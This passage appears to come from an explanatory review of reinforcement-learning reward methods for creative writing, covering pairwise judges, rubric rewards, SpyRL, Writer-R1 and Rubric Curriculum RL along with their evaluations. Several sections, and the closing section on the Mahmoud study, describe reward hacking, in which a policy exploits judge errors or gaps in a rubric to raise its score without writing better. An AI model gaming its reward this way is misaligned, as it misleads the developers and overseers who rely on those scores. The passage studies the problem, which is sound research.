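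People compared only the models that started from the fine-tuned writer. On 166 requests, Writing-R1 beat its starting point 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times. It beat the version trained on the scalar reward 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. If those two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the 46 untied requests nearly one time in five, so the human evidence that the pairwise method beats the scalar one is weak.

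*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reused the random reference with a judge trained for fiction. Professional screenwriters chose the continuation they preferred in each of more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning for the choices, and the researchers kept about 1,400 examples in which it agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which continuation it saw first. They used the rest, along with pairs on which several commercial models agreed, for reinforcement learning. The finished judge matched screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a scalar model of the same size.

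The writer was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, further pre-trained on stories and fine-tuned on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. It received character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, and wrote the next part of the story.

Li, Lei and colleagues then multiplied each +1 or −1 by a weight that depends on how confident the model was in its choice of words. A winning text earns 0.5 if the model was more confident than the median and 1.5 if it was less confident. A losing text earns −1.5 in the first case and −1 in the second. A story with an even chance of winning therefore earns an average of −0.5 if the model was more confident and +0.25 if it was less confident. The researchers meant the weights to stabilize training, but the weights also favor less predictable prose at equal quality. The weighted version had a 58.9% win rate against an unweighted one.

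Annotators who read stories for 300 new prompts preferred the trained model to its fine-tuned starting point in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the starting point in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model of 2025, the trained model won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the training method and changed only the judge. The model trained with the generative judge had a 62.7% win rate over the one trained with the scalar judge. The researchers attribute this to the generative judge's detailed critiques. But the writing model receives only the judge's final score, so the critiques can help only by improving that score. The scalar judge is also a weak baseline, since its 54.1% accuracy is barely better than guessing.

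### Rewarding a text for following its instructions

A judge of literary quality may rate a story highly even if it runs 200 words over the limit. *RLMR*, a 2026 paper by Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, combines two signals to deal with this. A scalar reward model trained on 200,000 human choices scores the writing. A general-purpose Qwen model then turns the request into a checklist and passes a response only if it meets every item. Because the checker is also a language model, it can make mistakes that a word-counting program can't.

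Simply averaging the two signals has a weakness. If most rollouts in a group break a rule, a well-written offender can still end up above the group's mean, and GRPO will reinforce it. RLMR instead takes a penalty δ off every offender's score, large enough to push even the best of them below the mean:

δ = (n × v + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of rollouts, k the number that break a rule, v the highest score among those k, S the sum of all the scores, and γ how far below the mean the highest-scoring rule-breaking rollout should end up.

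In the paper's example, three rollouts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, which lowers the second score to 4 and the mean to 5. GRPO's advantages become roughly +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Without the penalty, the first two rollouts would each have received +0.71.

The rule can heavily penalize good writing. Suppose three rollouts that score 9, 2 and 2 all break the word limit, and a fourth that scores 3 respects it. With γ at its usual value of 0.5, the penalty is 22. The rollout that scored 3 then gets an advantage of about +1.65, while the one that scored 9 gets an advantage just below zero.

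The researchers compared the possible rewards on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. ComplexBench, in the table below, tests requests that combine several constraints.

| Reward | WritingBench (of 10) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraint checker only | 5.73 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
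| Plain average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Rewarding only writing quality or only rule-following made the other worse. RLMR improved both, but much of its lead in writing depends on a filter that removes uninformative groups, such as those in which every rollout breaks a rule. Without the filter, it scored 7.34 on WritingBench, and its lead over a plain average of the two rewards fell from 0.80 points to 0.21.

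Human evaluators compared responses to 200 requests. RLMR won 45.5% of its comparisons with the writing-only model and 33.5% of those with the plain average. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which equals the 45.5% plus half a win for every comparison RLMR did not win.

Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, train a reward model to favor responses that follow instructions, without collecting preference judgments. They get one response to a request with several requirements, then delete some of the requirements and get a second response. If a deleted requirement says that the bear befriends a seal, the second story will probably leave the friendship out. The first response should therefore fit the full request better, so it becomes the chosen text in a training pair. They train a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then use it as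 the reward for GRPO on about 13,000 writing requests.

The resulting reward model nearly matches human annotators at this narrow job. Given five responses with progressively more requirements missing, it put all five in the right order 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.4% for human annotators and 45.3% for an existing reward model. But the pairs contain little information about prose quality. If one model writes both texts, they will be about equally well written, and the label will depend on which requirements are missing.

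Five models trained this way gained between 1.3 and 7.4 points out of 100 on WritingBench. Only automatic judges measured these gains. The model that improved most, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, rose by 11.7 points on length requirements and by 6.0 on literature and art, a difference one would expect from such a reward. Training the same model with the existing reward model raised its score by 4.2 points, so the special pairs account for less than half of its 7.4-point gain.

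### Turning writing into a question with an answer

A more radical option is to replace the writing with a task that has an answer key. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The policy reads the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers "A" or "B". A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO trains the policy on that reward.

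Developers train generative reward models the same way, but here the judge is also the model that people will later ask to write. The hope is that learning to recognize a better response also helps the model produce one. The reward measures taste to the extent that the labels reflect it. It doesn't measure the ability to carry a story through, because the policy never writes one during training.

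The policy trained on the quiz alone gave much shorter responses than a model trained with a reward model. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues added a reward model's score on a small set of ordinary prompts, with a weight of 0.1. The learned reward is therefore still the only one that scores the text directly.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the combined method beat ordinary reward-model training by 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. All the scoring was automatic. The averages are also weak evidence about fiction, because only two of the seven benchmarks test creative writing and the averages mix a ten-point scale with percentages.

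*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, a method that makes writing part of a game. The model being trained plays five players, who each write a story from the same prompt. Four of them, the civilians, see the whole prompt, while the fifth, the spy, sees a damaged version. The main text describes a prompt with 20% hidden, but the instructions in the appendix tell the players that the spy sees nothing. All five players then read the stories and vote on who the spy is.

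The environment chose the spy, so a program can check each vote, and a correct vote earns 1. The stories earn their reward from the number of votes against them. If s is the number of votes against the spy, m the number against a given civilian, and c the civilians' average, then

spy's reward = −β × (s − c)

civilian's reward = (β / 4) × (s − c) − λ × (m − c)

where β and λ set the strength of the two terms. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and one civilian gets the other two. The civilians average 0.5 votes, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The suspected civilian gets 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the three others get 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero. Because spies usually lose, the method then subtracts each role's running average. If the average spy has been getting −3, this one's −2.5 counts as a success.

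Training alternates between voting and writing so that the voters improve before their votes influence the stories. On mathematics, updating both at once made the model worse than it was at the start.

The label "verifiable" fits the votes better than the stories. A program can confirm who the spy was, but the writer's reward depends on whom the voters suspect, and the paper calls these rewards non-verifiable in its pseudocode. The voters are also told to look for shallow stories, weak narrative craft and clichés, so much of the reward is the model's opinion of literary quality. The game adds a check on whether that opinion helps to find the writer who lacked information.

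SpyRL thus rewards a story for using the details of its prompt and for whatever the voters' checklist names. It has no direct way to reward a quality that neither reveals the prompt nor appears on the list. It could even discourage originality, because the voters learn that honest players tend to converge on the same theme. However, ten doctoral students ranked SpyRL's responses above those of the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for novelty 80.0% of the time on one set of prompts and 84.5% on the other. They ranked SpyRL's responses higher overall 80.0% and 85.0% of the time, and higher for consistency 64.5% and 73.5% of the time. The responses were anonymous, and one student judged each of the 400 prompts.

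When GPT-4o judged the same kind of comparison, the overall win rates were 81.3% and 75.1%. SpyRL was about even with a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons. The rubric run was half as long, which favors SpyRL, but GPT-4o was both its grader and the final judge, which may favor the rubric. Wang and colleagues tested the game without a spy only on mathematics, where it did much worse, so we don't know how much the spy contributes to the stories.

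They also tested a model that had played the game only with mathematics problems. In creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4o, it beat the untrained model 40.9% of the time, while a model trained on summaries won 59.1%. Reinforcement learning on a checkable subject can evidently make a small model worse at writing.

### Predicting a published chapter

All the rewards described so far depend on human preferences or a model's judgments. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, derived their reward from published novels. They bought 30 books from 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, and used 22 for training. For each chapter, the policy gets an outline of the book, a summary of events so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed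 plan for the next chapter.

The reward measures whether the plan makes the author's real chapter easier to predict. A frozen copy of the original model reads the chapter with and without the plan, and the researchers compare its perplexity, a measure of surprise. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. The improvement is

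I = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100

A plan gets a reward of 0 if I is below 0.05, 0.5 if it is below 1, 0.9 if it is below 2, and 1 otherwise. If a plan lowers the perplexity from 12.00 to 11.82, I is 1.5 and the reward is 0.9. GRPO then updates the planner.

Before training, the plans made prediction worse by 0.06% on average. Afterwards, they improved it by 0.60% for historical fiction and up to 1.68% for science fiction. The effect multiplies over a chapter, so a 1% reduction in perplexity makes a particular 2,000-token chapter about 500 million times more likely.

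The frozen model wrote chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them in pairs. They preferred chapters from the trained planner to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to those from an untrained planner 64.7% of the time. Each percentage comes from only 20 judgments, some of them ties. The 64.7% is 11 wins out of 17, which could easily be chance. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated with readers' choices at 0.33, so the reward loosely tracks quality.

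Likelihood measures how well a plan predicts a professional author's decisions, so it gives no credit to a different chapter that would have been just as good. It also can't improve the prose directly, because the model that writes the sentences never changes. Readers clearly preferred the trained planner to no plan on creativity (81.2%) and language (80.0%), but showed little preference either way on plot (52.9%) or character (46.7%), even though one would expect plot to benefit most. With so few judgments, this pattern may be noise, or a detailed plan may mainly give the writer more specific things to describe. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since used the same task and reward.

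### How large the gains are

The teams chose different opponents and treated ties differently, so their headline win rates are not comparable. Leaving out ties helps a little.

| Method | Opponent | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1, Jia and colleagues | its fine-tuned start | people, 166 requests | won 78% of decided comparisons |
| Story writer, Li, Lei and colleagues | its fine-tuned start | people, 300 prompts | won 81% of decided comparisons |
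| SpyRL (4B), Wang and colleagues | its untrained start | people, 400 prompts | ranked higher 80% and 85% of the time |
| Chapter planner, Gurung and Lapata | same model without a plan | people, 20 judgments | won 76% of decided comparisons |
| RLMR, Liao and colleagues | writing-only reward | people, 200 requests | won 45.5% of all comparisons |
| Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues | its base model | **automatic only** | +1.40 of 10 on WritingBench |
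| Dropped requirements, Ren and colleagues | each model's start | **automatic only** | +1.3 to +7.4 of 100 on WritingBench |
| Multiple choice, Zhang and colleagues | reward-model training | **automatic only** | +2.6 and +3.29 on a mixed average |

In human evaluations, the trained models won between 76% and 85% of the time against their own starting points. These win rates are only partly comparable. Readers saw no difference in 64% of the comparisons between Writing-R1 and its starting point, but in only 10% of those for Li, Lei and colleagues' story writer. SpyRL's evaluators had to rank the responses, and they compared it with a small model that had no further training in writing.

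The advantages shrink when the opponent is the same model trained on a different reward. Writing-R1 won 28 and lost 18, and RLMR won a third of its comparisons with a plain average. Li, Lei and colleagues' 62.7% came against a model trained on a judge that was close to guessing. Readers clearly prefer these models' writing after some form of reinforcement learning, but the evidence for any particular reward is much weaker.

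Beating an earlier version of itself also doesn't show how far a model is from a good human writer. SpyRL's mathematics training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 6.7% to 20.0%, which shows both its improvement and its distance from a perfect score. The nearest equivalent for writing comes from Gurung and Lapata's early trials, which included chapters by the books' human authors. Readers chose those chapters almost every time, so the researchers left them out of the main study.

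## Rubrics as rewards

A reward model's score doesn't show which qualities of a text led to it. Teachers have long dealt with a similar problem by marking essays with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score each dimension of quality on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions. The 14 tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues applied to the *New Yorker* stories are an atomic rubric.

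A developer can use a rubric as a reward without collecting preference data, and can read and edit the criteria. *POLARIS* (2026), which uses a story-quality rubric to train small models to write long stories, adds that a reward model can become less reliable as the policy's stories diverge from its training texts. A language model still applies the rubric, though, and a policy can learn to exploit that model's weaknesses.

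### The weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards for GRPO. Each prompt has its own list of k criteria. Criterion j has a weight w_j, and a judge gives a verdict c_j, which is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the text meets:

reward = (w_1 × c_1 + … + w_k × c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

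Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the list is. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9, which a text earns by avoiding the error.

Gunjal and colleagues worked on medicine and science, but the formula applies just as well to the bear story. Suppose the policy writes four versions, A to D, and the judge gives these verdicts:

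| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No event contradicts an earlier one | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The story is 450 to 500 words long | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The friendship grows out of something the animals do together | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The ending does not spell out a moral | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
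| **Reward** | | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +0.94 | +0.94 | −1.41 | −0.47 |

The weights add up to 3.6. Story A meets criteria worth 2.9, so its reward is 2.9 / 3.6, or 0.81. Story B has a different fault but gets the same reward. An editor could cut A to length in a few minutes, while B needs a new middle section. The policy receives only the advantage, which doesn't directly show that A was too long or that B merely announced the friendship.

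With a single criterion, such as "the answer matches the known result", the formula reduces to the verdict, 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is therefore a special case of their method. The important difference is that a judge, rather than a program, has to give most verdicts on a story.

Partial credit also gives GRPO more to learn from. If a policy passes a pass-or-fail test one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail, and the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a model that rewrites search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in reward. A mixture of rubric scores and search results raised this to 44%.

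### Where the criteria come from

For each medical or scientific question, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model read a reference answer and write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during training. In the version that did best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which replaced the weighted sum.

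They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria.

| Reward for training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

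Removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not lower the score in a separate test (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), so the exact weights seem to matter less than the choice of criteria. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

Writing is at a disadvantage here because a story has no reference answer. Even in medicine, rubrics generated without one did about four points worse. A generated rubric can also repeat a mistake in its prompt. One published science question contains the word "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and its rubric gives high weight to explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

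### Showing the rubric to the writer

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from the writing request alone, in three steps. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model first proposes 15 to 20 dimensions of quality, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges overlapping dimensions and keeps five to eight. For the bear story, it would probably merge "warmth of the friendship" and "believable bond". Finally, it describes five to eight levels of performance for each dimension, with two points per level.

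The reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible. A bear story that scored 8 out of 10 for the friendship and 12 out of 16 for the plot would get a reward of 20 / 26, or 0.77. A dimension with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, although the instructions don't tie the number of levels to the dimension's importance.

Unlike in most rubric training, the writing model also sees the rubric, which the researchers append to the request. They built a set of 19,000 requests with rubrics. The large Qwen model wrote five responses to each of about 15,000 requests, and a smaller Qwen model learned to imitate the response with the highest rubric score. The researchers then trained the smaller model on the other 4,000 requests by reinforcement learning, with the large model as judge and a relative of GRPO that treats each text as a unit. For new requests, a second small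 model, RubricGen-4B, writes the rubric.

On WritingBench, rescaled here to run from 0 to 1, the 4-billion-parameter writer rose from 0.681 to 0.863, and an 8-billion-parameter version from 0.713 to 0.871. The smaller one outscored all 14 large and mid-sized general-purpose models in the comparison. The best of those was Kimi-K2, a far larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 0.859.

Reinforcement learning supplied about a quarter of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain:

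| Training | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Imitation with rubrics written in three steps | 0.816 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (Writer-R1) | 0.863 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. The three-step rubrics added more than that during imitation. They brought the small model to 0.816, above the 0.788 of the large model whose writing it had imitated. However, the small model had the advantages of learning only from the best of five responses and being given a rubric as it wrote.

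### A small model level with Kimi-K2

The comparison between Kimi-K2 and Writer-R1 is uneven because Kimi-K2 had no rubric to work from. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and, without training it further, had it revise its drafts up to four times using feedback based on RubricGen-4B's criteria. Its WritingBench score rose from 0.796 to 0.864, almost exactly Writer-R1's result, so a good rubric and a few revisions can apparently close the gap between a large model and the small trained one.

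WritingBench also suits this kind of training unusually well. According to *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), each request in the benchmark has its own five criteria, and a 7-billion-parameter critic scores the response against them. Writer-R1 was likewise trained to satisfy a handful of criteria specific to each request. On HelloBench, which has different tasks and a different judge, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.059, and its summarization score fell from 0.736 to 0.685.

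Accounts of the critic's training data differ. *LongWriter-Zero* reports that the critic was trained on 50,000 human-annotated samples and agrees with people 83% of the time. The benchmark's own paper, *WritingBench* (2025), describes the 50,000 examples as collected using language models. If models also scored those examples, a high WritingBench score partly measures how closely a text resembles what earlier models scored highly.

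Zhao and colleagues had other models score the same responses. All of them rated Writer-R1 well above its starting point, so the improvement isn't just a quirk of the critic. The scores for literature and art are less reassuring, however:

| Judge | Untrained 4B model | Writer-R1 4B | LongWriter-Zero 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench critic | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.461 | 0.651 | 0.682 |
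| GLM-5.1 | 0.388 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.444 | 0.612 | 0.610 |

The judges use their scales differently, so only scores in the same row can be compared. The critic scored Writer-R1 clearly higher than LongWriter-Zero, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning to write very long texts. Two of the other judges scored LongWriter-Zero higher, and the third scored them equally. These three judges also gave Writer-R1 its lowest scores, by a clear margin, in literature and art.

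Four human experts scored anonymous responses. Their average score rose from 0.546 for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model to 0.708 for Writer-R1, while LongWriter-Zero scored 0.684. This is good evidence that the training helped. But the experts applied WritingBench's own criteria, so their scores mainly measure how well the texts met their requirements and are weaker evidence of which texts people would rather read. The experts did not rate Kimi-K2, so the claim that a 4-billion-parameter model matches it is based only on automatic scores.

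### Judging a draft and writing one

Writer-R1 depends on a larger model for its rubrics, example texts and rewards. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to do without a stronger model by having a model improve by judging its own stories. This can work only if the model recognizes a good story more reliably than it writes one.

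They call this difference the generation-verification gap. Let G be the average quality of a single draft, and V the average quality of the draft that the model picks as the best of N. The model has a gap if, for some N,

V − G > 0

To look for one, they had Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write N stories for a prompt and compare every pair. The story that won most often was the model's pick, and GPT-5.2 then compared it with other stories. Picks beat single drafts more than half the time, even when N was 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

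With two drafts, the gap is the product of two quantities:

gap = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 0.5)

The accuracy here gives more weight to pairs of drafts that differ more in quality. Suppose two drafts of the bear story differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model picks the better one with 70% accuracy. Its choices raise the average quality by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.04, over choosing at random. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the training, a small update improves the average draft in proportion to this gain.

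The formula also shows how self-improvement can stop. The gap shrinks to zero if the policy's drafts all become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the policy learns to produce a flaw that the judge rewards, the judge's accuracy on pairs involving that flaw can fall below 50%, and further training makes the stories worse. The proof assumes a positive gap at the current stage of training, but the best-of-N experiment measured the gap only for the untrained models.

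### A new criterion every 100 steps

The policy writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model judges the stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is its win rate, the share of the seven other stories it beats. Writing-Zero also compared rollouts with each other, but it used only one of them, picked at random, as the reference.

Training starts with a single criterion, prompt alignment, which measures how fully a story covers its prompt. Every 100 steps the researchers add another, in this order: plot, character, tension, showing instead of telling, emotional resonance, subtlety of theme, pacing, atmosphere, dialogue, openings and endings, voice, and originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

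At step 250, for instance, three criteria are active. Suppose a story beats six of the other seven on character, three on prompt alignment and two on plot. Its reward is

0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 2/7 = 0.61

If every comparison has a winner, the group's average is 0.5. The training uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the story's advantage is 0.61 − 0.5, or +0.11. By step 1,200, all 13 criteria are active, and each of the 12 older ones has a weight of about 4%.

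The fixed average of 0.5 matters because stories in a pairwise contest can only gain at each other's expense, so the judge has to keep choosing between them. Absolute scores can climb until nearly every story gets close to full marks, leaving GRPO little difference to learn from. That happened when Motwani and colleagues trained on a static rubric with absolute scores, their version of Rubrics as Rewards. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, while the stories' win rate against the untrained model fluctuated without consistent improvement.

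Comparing texts on one criterion at a time should also make each verdict more informative. An overall verdict that weights 13 criteria equally carries roughly 1/169 as much information about originality as a comparison on originality alone.

The researchers chose 100 steps based on a test in which they trained each model on a single criterion for 200 steps. The stories improved on that criterion throughout, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then fell. Moving to another criterion at that point is meant to capture the benefit of each one before further training on it lowers overall quality.

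The number of verdicts grows quickly with the size of the group. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts per prompt. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a tournament could produce much the same ranking with fewer comparisons. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes two other methods from the same year, Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL, that combine rubrics with tournaments.

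### What the curriculum adds

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one written by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before training and one after 1,300 training steps. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.548, where 1 is perfect). They showed no significant preference for longer stories. Of the specific qualities they judged, the trained model did best on creativity (66.5%) and worst on coherence (61.5%).

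The annotators did not read stories from the static-rubric model or any partial version of the method, so their judgments show that the whole procedure improved the stories, but the evidence about which parts helped comes from automatic judges.

The FictionBench test uses GPT-5.2 to compare short stories. Creative Writing Bench, the second test below, uses the same judge with different prompts and instructions. All percentages are win rates against the untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

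| Version | FictionBench (%) | Creative Writing Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, absolute scores | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 55.7 | 61.4 |
| Static rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| Curriculum and pairwise comparison, equal weights | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| Full method | 73.9 | 69.3 |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the improvement. Without the curriculum, it raises the FictionBench win rate from 57.5% to 69.6%, and the curriculum adds 4.3 points more. With absolute scores, the curriculum makes almost no difference.

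Even those 4.3 points may be due to chance. Each FictionBench result comes from 280 verdicts, but these cover only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times. With so few pairs, a win rate can easily be off by six or seven points. There is stronger evidence that the full method beats the static rubric. Averaged over five training runs, the full method reached about 75%, while the static rubric leveled off between 55% and 65%.

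The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much either. Motwani and colleagues had arranged them from basic to advanced, but models trained with three random orders scored 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench. Among the same three models, Creative Writing Bench gave the highest Elo rating, which it computes from head-to-head comparisons, to the model with the lowest win rate (51.4%), and the lowest rating to the model with the highest win rate (72.1%). Small differences between versions on these tests therefore deserve little weight.

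The curriculum has a clearer effect on variety. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. The full method kept 93% of the starting model's entropy, compared with 73% for the static rubric. Without the curriculum, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps. The model trained with the full method also repeated phrases less, scoring 7.5 on a repetition measure, compared with 11.5 for the untrained model and 13.6 for the static-rubric model. By the gap formula, keeping the drafts varied should allow training to continue for longer.

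Another variant added the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its FictionBench win rate was 50.5%, so the penalty removed nearly all the improvement. The gains seem to require moving some distance from the starting model, which is also when a frozen judge is most likely to make mistakes.

### How far the gains go

The untrained 4-billion-parameter model is a weak baseline. On FictionBench, it beat the untrained 8-billion-parameter model from the same family only 12.1% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter one 1.8% of the time. Training raised these win rates to 40.0% and 27.9%, a large improvement, but the trained model still loses to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

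The method works on larger models. After training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the version it started from 75.2% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Most of that increase came between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, where the win rate reached 73.9%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that the method will become more effective in the largest models, but they tested nothing above 14 billion parameters. The stories were also short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens during training.

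The judges also disagreed about how much the writing had improved. On Creative Writing Bench, each judge compared stories in pairs and scored them individually against a 100-point rubric.

| Judge | Rubric score before | Rubric score after | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 65.4 |

Claude preferred the trained model's stories in most direct comparisons, but its preference was the weakest of any judge's. It also found no improvement when it scored each story alone. The average score fell by 0.8 points, which is small enough to be noise.

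### Absolute scores for facts and stories

Motwani and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model to answer health questions, using 13 general criteria such as factual correctness, completeness and attention to side effects. They added one every 50 steps. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model on HealthBench and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed.

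| Training | Full set (%) | Confirmed subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, absolute scores | +8.26 | +7.53 |
| Rubrics written for each question | +13.52 | +10.52 |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | +13.40 | +23.87 |
| Curriculum and pairwise comparison | +14.60 | +25.38 |

The curriculum produced most of the gain here. Switching from absolute scores to pairwise comparison added only 1.2 points on the full set and 1.5 on the subset, compared with 18.2 on FictionBench.

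The researchers' explanation is that health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check whether one answer lists a drug's side effects, and the verdict doesn't depend on other answers. The same judge has no fixed standard for whether a bear story has believable characters, and it may pass all eight stories. It can still pick the more believable bear when it compares two stories side by side. Absolute scores therefore lose little on factual criteria but can miss most differences between stories.

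Part of the contrast may come from the tests. HealthBench scores each answer alone, while FictionBench compares stories in pairs, so each test resembles one of the two training methods. On Creative Writing Bench, GPT-5.2 gave the two versions of the curriculum almost the same rubric scores, 49.8 for training with absolute scores and 50.1 for training with pairwise comparison. Their win rates differed more, at 61.4% and 69.3%. Either rubric scores are too coarse to show a real improvement, or pairwise training partly teaches a model to win pairwise comparisons.

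Evidence from law supports the first possibility. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), practicing lawyers assessed legal answers of three intended quality levels, both by rubric and by choosing the better of two answers. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, the lawyers' choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' ordering better when it compared answers than when it used the rubric. Legal answers contain plenty of factual points, so verifiable criteria aren't always enough for absolute scores to work well. The same review mentions an opposite case, where pairwise judging with a rubric only matched absolute rubric grading on American exams.

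A preference between two texts doesn't show which criteria either one met. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for absolute verdicts for this reason. If a judge has marked two stories against the same rubric, a developer can work out which scored higher, but a developer who has only the preference can't recover the marks. The argument assumes that the marks are accurate, and that assumption is weak for stories. Rubric Curriculum RL recovers some of the lost detail by comparing stories on one criterion at a time, although a story that beats all seven others on character may still have dull characters.

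## How a model can satisfy its rubric without writing better

A rubric score can rise during training without the texts improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The judge may credit a text for a criterion it doesn't meet, or may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. A better judge reduces the first problem but can't add a missing criterion.

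### Credit for criteria that the text doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. In a test before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

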